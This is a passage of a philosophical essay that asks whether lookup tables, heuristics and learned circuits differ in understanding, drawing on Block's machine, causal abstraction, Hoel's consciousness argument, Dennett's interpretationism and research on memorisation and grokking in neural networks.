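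Yetman does not make the capacity to misrepresent a condition for representation. A driver with an accurate map will reliably get lost if she lines it up backwards, and a driver with a mostly wrong map will do well if it shows the highways correctly and she stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the condition redundant for beliefs. The condition is still useful for comparing methods of adding. If someone forgets the carried 1, the answer is too small by exactly ten and we can trace the mistake to the carry, whereas a wrong entry in a table of sums is only a wrong answer.

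Heuristics can satisfy Yetman's conditions too. He discusses a finding that the language model BERT tended to judge that one sentence followed from another if all its words appeared in the other. By this rule, "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor paid the actor". The rule works well on common test sets but fails on sets designed to include counterexamples. Yetman concludes that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends, as with the right-turn rule, on the range of cases one wants to explain.

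### Setting the carry by hand

Researchers test whether a state is a cause by intervening on it. Millière and Buckner describe the standard philosophical account, under which X directly causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Causal abstraction extends this test from single causes to whole algorithms.

A researcher begins by writing the algorithm as a set of variables. For column addition of 10a + b and 10c + d, they are

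- the carry k, which is 1 if b + d is at least 10, and otherwise 0
- the units digit u, which is the last digit of b + d
- the answer, which is 10(a + c + k) + u.

Changing k from 0 to 1 while leaving a, c and u the same raises the answer by exactly 10 in every sum. The tens digit goes up by one, or goes from 9 to 0 and carries 1 to the hundreds.

The researcher also needs a map that translates the network's internal states into values of these variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition of causal abstraction. Roughly, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, the researcher changes the network's state, lets the network run and translates the outcome. In the second, the researcher translates the state first, makes the matching change in the algorithm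 and lets the algorithm run.

Researchers mostly test swaps, such as copying the carry from 31 + 52 into 36 + 59. They score a hypothesis by the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. This score needs a baseline because two randomly chosen sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time, and swapping their carries should then change nothing. So in a network that adds correctly, even activity with no effect on the answer would score 50.5%.

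### Why the tree passes the test

A flat table has no carry to set. When the machine has matched "36 + 59" against its 10,000 lines, its only relevant state is the line it has found. One could imitate removing the carry by forcing the machine onto another line, such as 32 + 53 = 85, but this can't work for every sum. Setting the carry to 1 in 99 + 90 makes column addition give 199, and the largest answer in the table is 198.

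However, a table that a machine searches step by step, like Block's tree, can pass the carry test. Suppose a machine reads the last digits of two numbers, writes the last digit of the answer, then reads the first digits and writes the rest. The last digits take it to one of 100 positions in a tree. Each position has its own list of 100 endings, one for each pair of first digits, so the tree stores all 10,000 cases separately. For 36 + 59, the machine goes to the position for 6 and 9 and writes 5. If a researcher then moves it to the position for 1 and 2, it looks up 3 and 5 in that position's list and writes 8 instead of 9. The answer becomes 85, as column addition predicts, and every other swap also gives the result that column addition predicts.

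The current position in Block's conversational tree is also a cause of what the machine types. If the judge has said that his name is Pradeep, the machine is in a part of the tree where the replies use that name. Moving the machine to the matching place in the part for a judge named Fred would make it type "Fred" instead. The position carries information about the name and affects the machine's replies however the judge continues, so it seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions for representing the judge's name. Yetman could accept this, because he stays neutral about whether representations amount to thought or understanding. But then his conditions can't explain why Block's tree isn't intelligent.

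The tree lacks shared parts. The adding tree has 45 positions for pairs of last digits that need a carry, and the lists below them are identical copies. Suppose someone changes the ending for the tens digits 3 and 5 from 9 to 7 in the list below 6 and 9. Only 36 + 59 goes wrong. A machine that carries needs only two lists, one for sums with a carry and one for sums without. The same change to its list for sums with a carry makes 45 sums go wrong, including 37 + 58 and 39 + 59.

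So one part of the system has to do the same job in all the cases that share a feature, and it must be possible to change that part without changing the rest. An internal state that merely affects the answer isn't enough. McDermott's storage slot for the judge's name meets this standard, but the position in Block's tree doesn't, because the only way to change the name there is to move the machine to a separately written set of replies.

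Shared parts also explain why compression is good evidence. Merging all the positions in the adding tree that have identical lists reduces the 10,000 endings to 200 and leaves two positions, "carry" and "no carry". The merged tree is smaller because it uses a feature of addition that the original does not use.

The pocket calculator is a problem for the causal proposal too, because it has the right structure for adding but isn't intelligent. The proposal is therefore a better test of whether a system can really add than of whether it is intelligent. To make it a test of intelligence, its supporters have to require the right structure across many unrelated subjects, as supporters of compression required right answers across many subjects.

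### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a more technical problem, which is that its verdicts depend on the map between the network and the algorithm. Because networks often spread information over many units, researchers use a reversible function to turn a layer's activity into a new set of numbers, and look for the carry in some of those numbers. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how complicated this function can be, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network, given five conditions:

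- One can list the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, some possible activity leads to each output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for real networks, though they note that the second and third can fail. These two conditions make the matching possible. Because each input produces different activity in the network, the function can identify the input from that activity. Because the network can produce every output, the function can then select activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The function can therefore do all of the addition, leaving the network only to turn the selected activity into the output.

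Even a network built as a table seems to meet the conditions. Suppose it has one unit for each of the 10,000 sums, and each unit votes for the digits of its answer. The network can then output 199, which is not the answer to any of the sums, if a researcher activates three units at once. For example, units with the answers 189, 190 and 099 produce 199 by majority vote on each digit. With a complicated enough function, a researcher could "find" column addition in this network.

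Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia language models and a version of the name-finding task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver's name came first or second. The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. The researchers could still match the algorithm to them, but less accurately than to the larger models. They also got a perfect match for untrained models with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

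Complicated functions can also hide differences that simpler ones reveal. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, simple functions found the results of the comparisons in the early layers but had much more trouble in the third layer. Complicated functions found them almost equally well in every layer.

Block's remark about his simulator faces a similar difficulty. The robot's operator keeps descriptions of your mental states up to date, changing one because another has changed. Some mapping would therefore match the causal relations among the descriptions to those among your mental states. Whether the match means anything depends on how much of the matching structure comes from the mapping rather than from the descriptions themselves.

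### Restricting the map

Researchers usually restrict the functions to linear ones, which can rotate or reflect the pattern of activity but not bend it. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, scores from linear functions improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while the most complicated function scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the linear functions' scores reflected what the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. They can also miss information, since researchers have found that networks encode some features non-linearly.

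Another option is to weigh a function's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers tried this with probes, which raise the same problem, but never agreed on how to balance the two. One can also require the function to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested functions on sentences containing names that weren't in the functions' training data, the scores were low.

Simple functions are better for testing whether the network uses a carry, though nobody knows exactly how simple they must be. The network's later layers have only a limited ability to extract information from earlier ones, so a function far more powerful than those layers can find a "carry" that they could never have used. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper about representation in brains and computers, similarly argues that information in one brain area may not count as a representation if it isn't available to the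 rest of the system, because it would then play no role in behaviour.

A network may have more than one correct explanation, even when it computes a simple function. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can match the same network. Some of these algorithms are compatible, because one may describe the computation in less detail than another, but others conflict. For example, adding the last digits of two numbers produces a carry exactly when the last digit of the answer is smaller than both of them. In 36 + 59, the answer ends in 5, which is smaller than 6 and 9. One algorithm could compute the carry by checking whether 6 + 9 is at least 10, and another by comparing 5 with 6. Swapping only the carry can't show which algorithm the network uses, but changing the answer's last digit can, because this affects the carry only if the network makes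 the comparison.

This uncertainty weakens the distinction between tables and algorithms less than one might expect. Both algorithms have a carry that does the same job in every sum, and a researcher can establish that the network has such a carry without knowing which algorithm it uses. A list of inputs and outputs also matches every network, but only because it omits everything that happens between them. A network is more than a table if a more detailed description also fits it and the mapping between the two is too simple to do the sums itself.

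### Hoel's substitute for a language model

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) uses a lookup table to argue that current language models aren't conscious. His argument is based on what it takes to test a theory of consciousness, rather than on the intuition that a table is mindless.

Such a theory predicts what a system experiences from facts about how it works. Scientists test the prediction against what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a person's report of seeing a flash. Suppose they replace the system with one that works differently but behaves in exactly the same way. Their inference stays the same, so if the theory now predicts a different experience, the prediction and the inference no longer agree, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the theory must always make the same prediction for systems that behave alike, it merely restates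 their behaviour. No experiment could count against it, and Hoel calls it trivial.

A table has no internal dynamics, so a theory on which it is conscious could rely only on its inputs and outputs, which would make the theory trivial. Hoel connects the table to a language model through a third system. By a standard theorem, a network with one extremely wide middle layer can approximate the model's responses as closely as one likes, and a table can list that network's responses. Suppose that, according to some theory, the language model is conscious because it has many layers. The wide network lacks them but gives the same responses, so Hoel counts the theory as falsified. He argues that the same objection applies to any property that changes between the model and the table. A theory that relies only on the responses, which all three systems share, is trivial. He concludes that no theory that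 is both testable and informative could count the model as conscious, so if some theory of this kind is true, the model isn't conscious.

This reasoning would also rule out theories that explain consciousness by causal structure or compression, because both can change while a system's responses stay the same. It seems to count against human consciousness too. Hoel answers that people learn continually, so hearing a question once may change how someone answers it the second time. A fixed table can imitate this only if it receives the whole history with each question, and Hoel thinks it is then no longer a proper substitute because its inputs differ. A deployed language model already works this way, since its weights are fixed and it receives the whole conversation at every turn. Hoel presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and he leaves open whether models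 might be conscious during training.

Block's tree makes this answer look weaker. The machine's position in the tree changes with every remark, so it can answer the same question differently the second time without receiving the conversation again. Hoel allows that a substitute might learn by changing its internal memory, and he says he hasn't ruled out every substitute for a learning system. But if moving through a tree counts as learning, then requiring a system to learn doesn't rule out a substitute that is little more than a table. Otherwise, Hoel needs an account of learning that involves more than changes in how a system responds.

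In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta raises a different objection, that nobody could build the table. Pythia-12b is a small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its outputs for every possible input would need about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. A table that can't exist has no behaviour from which to infer anything about its experience.

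In a reply under the post, Hoel (apparently) argues that testability shouldn't depend on resources. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, they couldn't dismiss the problem just because the machine was too big to build. This is close to Block's defence of his own machine, and it is reasonable if Hoel's point is about what theories imply. But julianrdcosta is right that it removes one of Hoel's reasons for treating people differently from language models. Hoel suggests that some physical obstacle might rule out substitutes for humans, and he can't rely on such an obstacle if physical limits don't matter for language models. His argument from continual learning doesn't depend on such an obstacle.

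Even if Hoel is right about consciousness, it doesn't follow that language models lack intelligence. He considers them intelligent himself, though he suspects that their lack of continual learning limits how well they adapt to novelty. An example in julianrdcosta's post helps show why consciousness and intelligence are separate questions. One chip stores the 100 products of two single digits in memory, while another has a small circuit that computes them by shifting and adding, with partial results and carries. Both output 56 for 7 × 8.

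Only the second chip works out its answers, and an engineer could confirm this by changing one of its partial results and watching the answer change. Hoel's reasoning, if it applied to multiplication, would count that claim as falsified because the two chips give identical outputs. The inside of the chip is evidence in its own right because we know what working out a product involves. Hoel assumes that for consciousness, only behaviour provides evidence that doesn't presuppose a theory.

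Intelligence is harder to define than multiplication, but Block treats how a system processes information as evidence about whether it is intelligent. So a table that gave the same responses as a language model would not refute a theory on which only the model is intelligent.

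## The view that there is no single dividing line

A pocket calculator has all the features that Block's machine lacks according to the three proposals, yet few people would call a calculator intelligent. There may be no single feature that separates intelligent systems from all others. Some philosophers argue that understanding comes in several kinds and degrees. Others, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well, however it works inside.

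### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea, which they find in Wittgenstein and many later writers, that understanding consists in seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers. A system has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things into facts, and principled understanding if it connects many facts through a rule that yields them all.

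Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The pattern occurred when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, even in other languages or under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and when the model received a picture of the bridge. It reached its highest levels only for this bridge, so it wasn't a pattern for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was itself the Golden Gate Bridge.

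The last result shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes. But raising the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in an artificial state, which can make the result misleading. The researchers found the pattern using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many separate patterns. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers disagree about how reliably this method finds patterns the model itself uses.

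To represent a fact, a network must also link concepts. When the pattern that stands for the bridge is strong enough, the weights of a feed-forward layer can add another pattern that stands for being in San Francisco. Experiments that interfere with these layers suggest that models recall many facts this way. A network may also keep track of facts that change, such as the position on a game board.

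Recalling that the bridge is in San Francisco is a kind of lookup, so this account counts some lookup as understanding. This recall differs from what Block's machine does because the same stored link serves every description of the bridge, and the result can be used to answer many different questions. Block's tree would have to store the fact again in every branch where it came up.

To show that a network has learned a principle, researchers have to find a circuit that produces the right answers for a whole class of inputs, and show that the network depends on it. The main example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a simpler circuit, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later says "Michael" again. One component has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and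 another finds the word with that mark and copies it. This works for random words too, much as McDermott's storage slot works for any name the judge gives, so the circuit is clearly not a list of stored phrases. Beckmann and Queloz still don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect facts.

The tiers don't always build on one another. The addition network receives each number in only one form, so it has no varied descriptions to connect, yet it reaches the top tier. A language model could have a rich concept of a bridge without having learned any principle of engineering. The tiers are better treated as three respects in which a system can understand more or less.

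Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles a model learned in training from those it discovers when it meets a new problem. The usual test of such discovery is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored highly on the original set in December 2024, so their claim that language models typically find such puzzles hard is out of date for that set. A high score doesn't show how the model found the rules, so it can't replace evidence from inside the model.

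### Many mechanisms at once

A model can understand some things and merely recite others, even within one answer. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. For example, Claude 3.5 uses at least two mechanisms to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely. Models also add numbers by combining several partial methods.

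In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, Merullo and colleagues looked for this mixture across whole models. They separated weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made the models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but they largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text they were given. This supports the idea of a mixture. However, it groups factual knowledge with recitation, while the tiers count factual knowledge as understanding.

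A good mechanism doesn't always determine a model's answer. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content can outweigh it. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and vegetations being "institutions" than one with the same form about apples and fruit.

Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. In 1983, the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people, too, judge syllogisms partly by whether they believe the conclusion.

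### Attributing beliefs without looking inside

Dennett is the best-known interpretationist. A textbook page on his view, *The Intentional Stance*, uses a chess computer as an example. One can study the physics of its chips or the design of its program. One can also adopt the intentional stance by treating the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, and predicting that it will make a good move.

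In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) explains why this doesn't give beliefs to everything. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. The intentional stance lets us make a vast number of successful predictions about people that would otherwise be very hard to make. Dennett also denies that belief has a sharp boundary. If you keep modifying an FM radio tuner, engineers may eventually be unable to say whether it is a bad FM tuner or not one at all, and this doesn't trouble them.

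He asks us to imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who laugh at all the same jokes but whose brains process the jokes slightly differently. If the difference could never show up in their behaviour, he thinks it is too fine to matter to psychology. But if scientists could read a shopping list in someone's brain, he would count it as the same sort of evidence as a list on paper. So an interpretationist can use probes and interventions to help decide what a system believes without requiring it to have any particular mechanism.

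Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this approach to language models. On their account of interpretationism, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Inner states are not directly relevant, so their main worry is unstable behaviour. A slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see what goal it is pursuing. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps all the behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Programs that use language models to write software look more like agents, because they make plans, run tests and retry when something fails. But their goals come from the user, and many of them remember nothing between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question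 open.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss memorisation separately, as an objection to the claim that models represent the world. A system that memorises can represent something if that only means carrying information about it, but may not if representing requires a robust model of the world. They reply that networks don't merely memorise, and cite the one that learned modular addition and another that plays Othello. These examples show that training can produce more than memorisation, but both are small networks trained on one task, so they can't show how a chatbot answers a particular question.

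For an interpretationist, memorisation matters when it affects behaviour. A system that has memorised its answers will probably stop behaving as if it has beliefs when the questions become unfamiliar. Block's machine is a much harder case because it never stops behaving that way.

### What interpretationists can say about Block's machine

An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs. If the judge says that his name is Pradeep, the machine will then act like someone who believes him. Dennett comes close to accepting this when he argues that looking answers up does not show mindlessness. A navigator takes a book of precomputed results to sea because doing the hard mathematics in advance is sensible. If we learned that Oscar Wilde lay awake composing witty replies for every occasion, we might be disappointed, but they would still be his jokes. Dennett concludes that if a contestant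 in a Turing test turned out to use a giant table, an intelligent agent could still be at work, although we might not know who it was.

A realist, who thinks that having beliefs depends on having the right inner states, can agree with nearly all of this. Wilde understands his jokes and can tell when one fits. If he died and left only a card index of replies, nobody would call the cards witty in the way he was. Block likewise credits his machine's replies to its programmers. The belief that the judge is called Pradeep explains why they wrote certain replies, but the machine types those replies because they are next in the tree. If the table had arisen by accident, the belief wouldn't even explain why it contained them. An interpretationist can still insist that the machine has the belief, but has to give up the idea that beliefs explain how their owner comes to act.

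Another option is to add a condition on internal structure. Dennett says that a brain full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs, because a believer needs structure, including parts that change state when its beliefs change. If this is part of what belief is, he has accepted that inner processing matters in its own right, which was also Block's reply to his proposed limit on search. The condition is also too weak to exclude Block's tree, since the machine moves to a different position when it learns the judge's name. Excluding the tree would require adding something like the condition that different replies share parts.

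Dennett prefers to set Block's machine aside. He thinks believers need inner structure as a matter of fact, not by definition. He compares the machine to a cow that gives birth to a shark, and thinks biologists needn't decide what to call the offspring. He says that if he met a believer without the right structure, "what to call it will be the least of my worries", because his whole theory would have failed.

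Dennett supports this with the example of magnets. He says physicists know that things that attract iron have a certain internal alignment, and they aren't interested in imaginary exceptions. But there are real exceptions, such as a coil of wire carrying a current, which attracts iron without any such alignment. Physicists call the coil a magnet, as Dennett might expect, but they also care about the difference, because the coil stops attracting iron when the current stops. A realist can say that inner differences matter in minds for the same reason.

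Even if we set aside the complete table, partial ones remain. A language model may recite its answers on familiar subjects, and this is not rare. An interpretationist can respond that the model's answers to other questions will reveal the recitation. That is a good reply about real systems, but it makes the verdict depend on behaviour nobody has yet seen. Evidence about the mechanism is often the best guide to that behaviour.

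### Why remembering 7 × 8 doesn't count against a person

People also look up some answers in memory. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than working it out. When they make a mistake, they tend to give another product from the same row or column of the multiplication table, such as 48 or 63, rather than a near miss such as 57. Retrieval would explain these errors, but nobody concludes from them that these adults don't understand multiplication.

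Young children mix retrieval with other methods when they add. In a study published in 1987, the psychologist Robert Siegler asked children after each sum how they had done it. They reported counting up from the larger number only a minority of the time. They also remembered answers, counted from one, broke sums into easier ones, or guessed. Yet their average solution times made it look as if they always counted up from the larger number. Average performance can hide a mix of methods in a neural network too.

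In a model Siegler developed with Jeff Shrager, a child gives a remembered answer if it comes to mind strongly enough, and otherwise uses a method such as counting. Each time the child works out an answer, the memory of it gets stronger, so the child gradually comes to rely mainly on memory.

A child who learned the multiplication table by chanting it may understand multiplication as well as one who worked out each product. Her understanding depends on what else she can do now, such as check that 7 × 8 is 56 by adding 7 to 49, work the answer out again if she forgets it, or use it to find how many chairs there are in seven rows of eight. Someone who could only recite the hundred products would know the table but not how to multiply, and would be stuck on 13 × 12.

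The same standard can apply to a network. Researchers could test whether it uses a stored product by changing that product from 56 to 54 inside the network and seeing whether its answers about rows of chairs change too. They could test whether it checks the product by seeing whether another mechanism corrects the error.

The evidence on checking is mixed. Beckmann and Queloz say that a model's mechanisms mostly work without central control. They mention patterns that reflect a model's confidence in its knowledge, but regard these as isolated checks. A chatbot can also write out a calculation and compare the result with the answer it recalled. This should count as a check even though it happens in writing, as long as it can change the final answer. But a network that passes these tests for multiplication may still only recite its answers about history.

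### Whether a graded view avoids the question

One might object that talking about degrees just avoids Block's question. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of their conditions for representation to some degree, and say that language models meet them to a higher degree. If nearly every system meets the conditions to some degree, then learning that a particular system does is not very informative. Anyone who holds a graded view has to specify what the degrees measure and allow some systems to score zero.

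The tiers work better here because they measure which connections a system makes and how many cases those connections cover. A pure table makes no connections, so it gets no credit for understanding. In the list of 10,000 two-digit sums, for example, nothing connects 36 + 59 with 37 + 58, although both need a carry and both come to 95. Beckmann and Queloz say that models which rely purely on memorised answers clearly fail to understand, and the same is true of Block's machine.

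They judge shallow shortcuts the same way, which is too harsh on some heuristics. The rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 covers every sum with those endings, and it uses exactly the feature that determines the last digit. It deserves some credit, though less than a rule that covers every pair of endings. A rule that accepts an inference because its sentences share words deserves much less, since shared words don't make an inference valid.

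Column addition fully counts as a principle, and a calculator gets full credit for using it. That credit is not a judgment of the calculator's intelligence. The calculator has only one principle, no concept of anything one might want to count, and no way to detect that it is adding the wrong numbers.

An interpretationist, by contrast, can't rank the three methods on their handling of two-digit sums, because they all behave identically. On this view, none of them has beliefs either, because attributing beliefs to something that only adds predicts nothing beyond what a description of its task already does. Only column addition gives the right answer to 136 + 259, but to predict this before anyone has tried a longer sum, an interpretationist has to look at how each method works.

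## Networks that change from memorising to computing

The same neural network design can store its training examples in one experiment and use a general method in another, and some networks change from storing to computing during training. The network's size and layout stay the same, so they can't explain the difference.

### Labels with nothing to learn

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the classic demonstration of memorising in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained image networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled "ship". A network can get such labels right only by storing which label goes with which photograph.

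A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned the true labels of all its training images and classified about 86% of new images correctly. The same design, trained in the same way, also learned all the labels when they were assigned at random. It then classified 9.78% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small factor. A larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could also learn labels for images made of random dots.

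A perfect score on the training examples doesn't show whether a network has found a rule. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the training labels, the networks still fitted every label, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. So these networks learned the remaining pattern and stored the exceptions individually.

The result was a problem for theorists, who had hoped to explain why large networks do well on new examples by saying that they can only represent fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network limited to simple rules would fail to learn random labels, but these networks do learn them. If trained networks favour simple rules, the reason must lie in the training or the data.

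Later work found that even a network trained on random labels is more than a lookup table. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) took networks that had learned random labels and trained them further on new images. The earlier training helped under some conditions, which means the networks had learned something general about images while memorising. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

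### Storing examples or storing features

Zhang and colleagues judged their networks by the answers the networks gave. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues examined how a network represents a memorised example internally, using a network small enough to draw. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, and each feature is zero 99.9% of the time. The network must compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct the list from them.

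With few training examples, the network's two-number codes for them lie at the corners of a regular polygon, one example per corner. The network has stored the examples themselves. With many thousands of examples, five of the features form a pentagon instead, and the network mostly ignores the rest. These features can appear in any input, so storing them also helps with new inputs. However, the network still reconstructs most inputs badly because it keeps only five of 10,000 features. Between the two extremes the codes are messy, and over part of this range more training data makes the network worse on new inputs.

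Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern. In Jermyn's version, general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and nobody could say why. He also found that general features appeared after each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training data, however strongly training penalised large weights. When he included one example five times among 30,000, the network stored that example in place of one of the five features. So one small network can hold a memorised example alongside general features.

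Henighan and colleagues called their account of memorisation naive and expected it to be too simple for real models. Their network also only has to copy its input, so it can't show what happens when a rule replaces stored answers. Researchers used arithmetic tasks to study that change.

### How a small network adds modulo 113

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported an effect called grokking, in which small networks can fit their training examples perfectly, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then start getting the new ones right without any change to the training.

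In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network that groks addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums), when it rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened from five different random starting points.

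The trained network adds by rotation, as on a clock, but with five dials that each have 113 evenly spaced marks. The number *a* sits at mark *k* × *a*, where *k* is 14 on the first dial and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. On the first dial, 100 sits at mark 1,400, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks, and 50 sits at mark 700, which is six full turns and 22 marks. Adding 44 and 22 gives 66, which is the mark for the right answer, 37.

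The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and it combines two positions with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

where *w* is 2π*k*/113. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five dials. For the right answer all five cosines are 1, so no other answer can score higher.

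One dial wouldn't be enough in practice. On the first dial, 45 is at mark 65, right next to 37, so the two answers get almost the same score, but on the second dial they are nearly opposite each other. If the five dials count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

The first step is still a lookup. The network stores the position of each of the 113 numbers on each dial, but not their sums. Similarly, someone who adds in columns remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 and uses that to work out larger sums.

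### Removing the dials

Several kinds of evidence support this description. Of the 56 possible values of *k*, only six appear significantly in the weights that read in the numbers, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The weighted sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Most of the 512 units in the middle layer closely follow a simple formula involving a single dial.

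Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 middle-layer units with the values that the formulas give, and the network's accuracy didn't change. They then deleted everything the middle layer passes on except the sines and cosines for the five dials. This halved the network's already tiny error, so the deleted activity had been slightly harmful. When they instead deleted the sines and cosines and kept everything else, the network did worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers. Removing any one dial from the output raised the error considerably, while removing any other value of *k* did no damage.

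This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the network depends on the dials and on very little else. It holds for one kind of network, though. Training on addition doesn't determine which general method a network learns, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) notes that different designs learn different procedures for the same sums. Researchers have named two of these procedures "clock" and "pizza".

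### The rule forms before the answers improve

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five dials the finished network used, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured the network's error with only those dials kept, and its error on the training sums with those dials removed. Removing the dials should make little difference if the network has memorised the training sums, but should make it do much worse if it computes the answers.

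Training had three phases. In the first, up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums. Its error on them fell, and would have fallen just as much with the dials removed.

From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the network's answers hardly changed. It still got the training sums right and the others wrong. But it relied increasingly on the dials, even for sums it had already memorised, and the answers the dials gave on their own kept improving. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation.

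From epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000, in a phase called cleanup, the memorised material faded. Accuracy on sums outside the training set rose sharply only then. The general circuit was in place well before, but the memorising weights also produce scores for these sums, and those scores are wrong. They plausibly outweighed the circuit's answers until training had shrunk those weights enough.

The sudden jump is therefore misleading, because the change inside the network takes thousands of epochs. But nobody could have used these measurements to forecast the jump, because making them requires knowing the finished network's dials. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when a jump will come.

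Networks do not always memorise first. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough training data, the errors on sums seen in training and on new sums fall together. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking in all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication, but no delayed generalisation in any of the 15 trained on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. Some of those 15 learned the rule before they had finished fitting the training examples. In the 12,000-parameter networks studied in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), memorisation came only slightly before generalisation.

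### Why a rule can cost less than a memory

A network that already gets every training sum right seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find the reason in weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights. What training reduces is then

error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, training can still reduce the error by giving the right answers higher scores, and this normally takes larger weights. The penalty pushes the other way. If two circuits both give right answers, training can lower the total by strengthening the one that produces high scores from small weights and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues call the first circuit more efficient.

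The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient, meaning which one produces the same scores with smaller weights. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A general circuit, such as one that adds by rotation, already gives the right answer to new sums, so it needs no larger weights for 10,000 sums than for 4,000. Memorising is therefore more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the general circuit is more efficient above it. Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

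Varma and colleagues tested the first part of this by making pure memorisers and pure adders. They made the memorisers by training networks on random answers, as Zhang and colleagues had done. For the adders, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric part. The memorisers needed larger weights to reach a given score when they had more examples to store, but the adders didn't.

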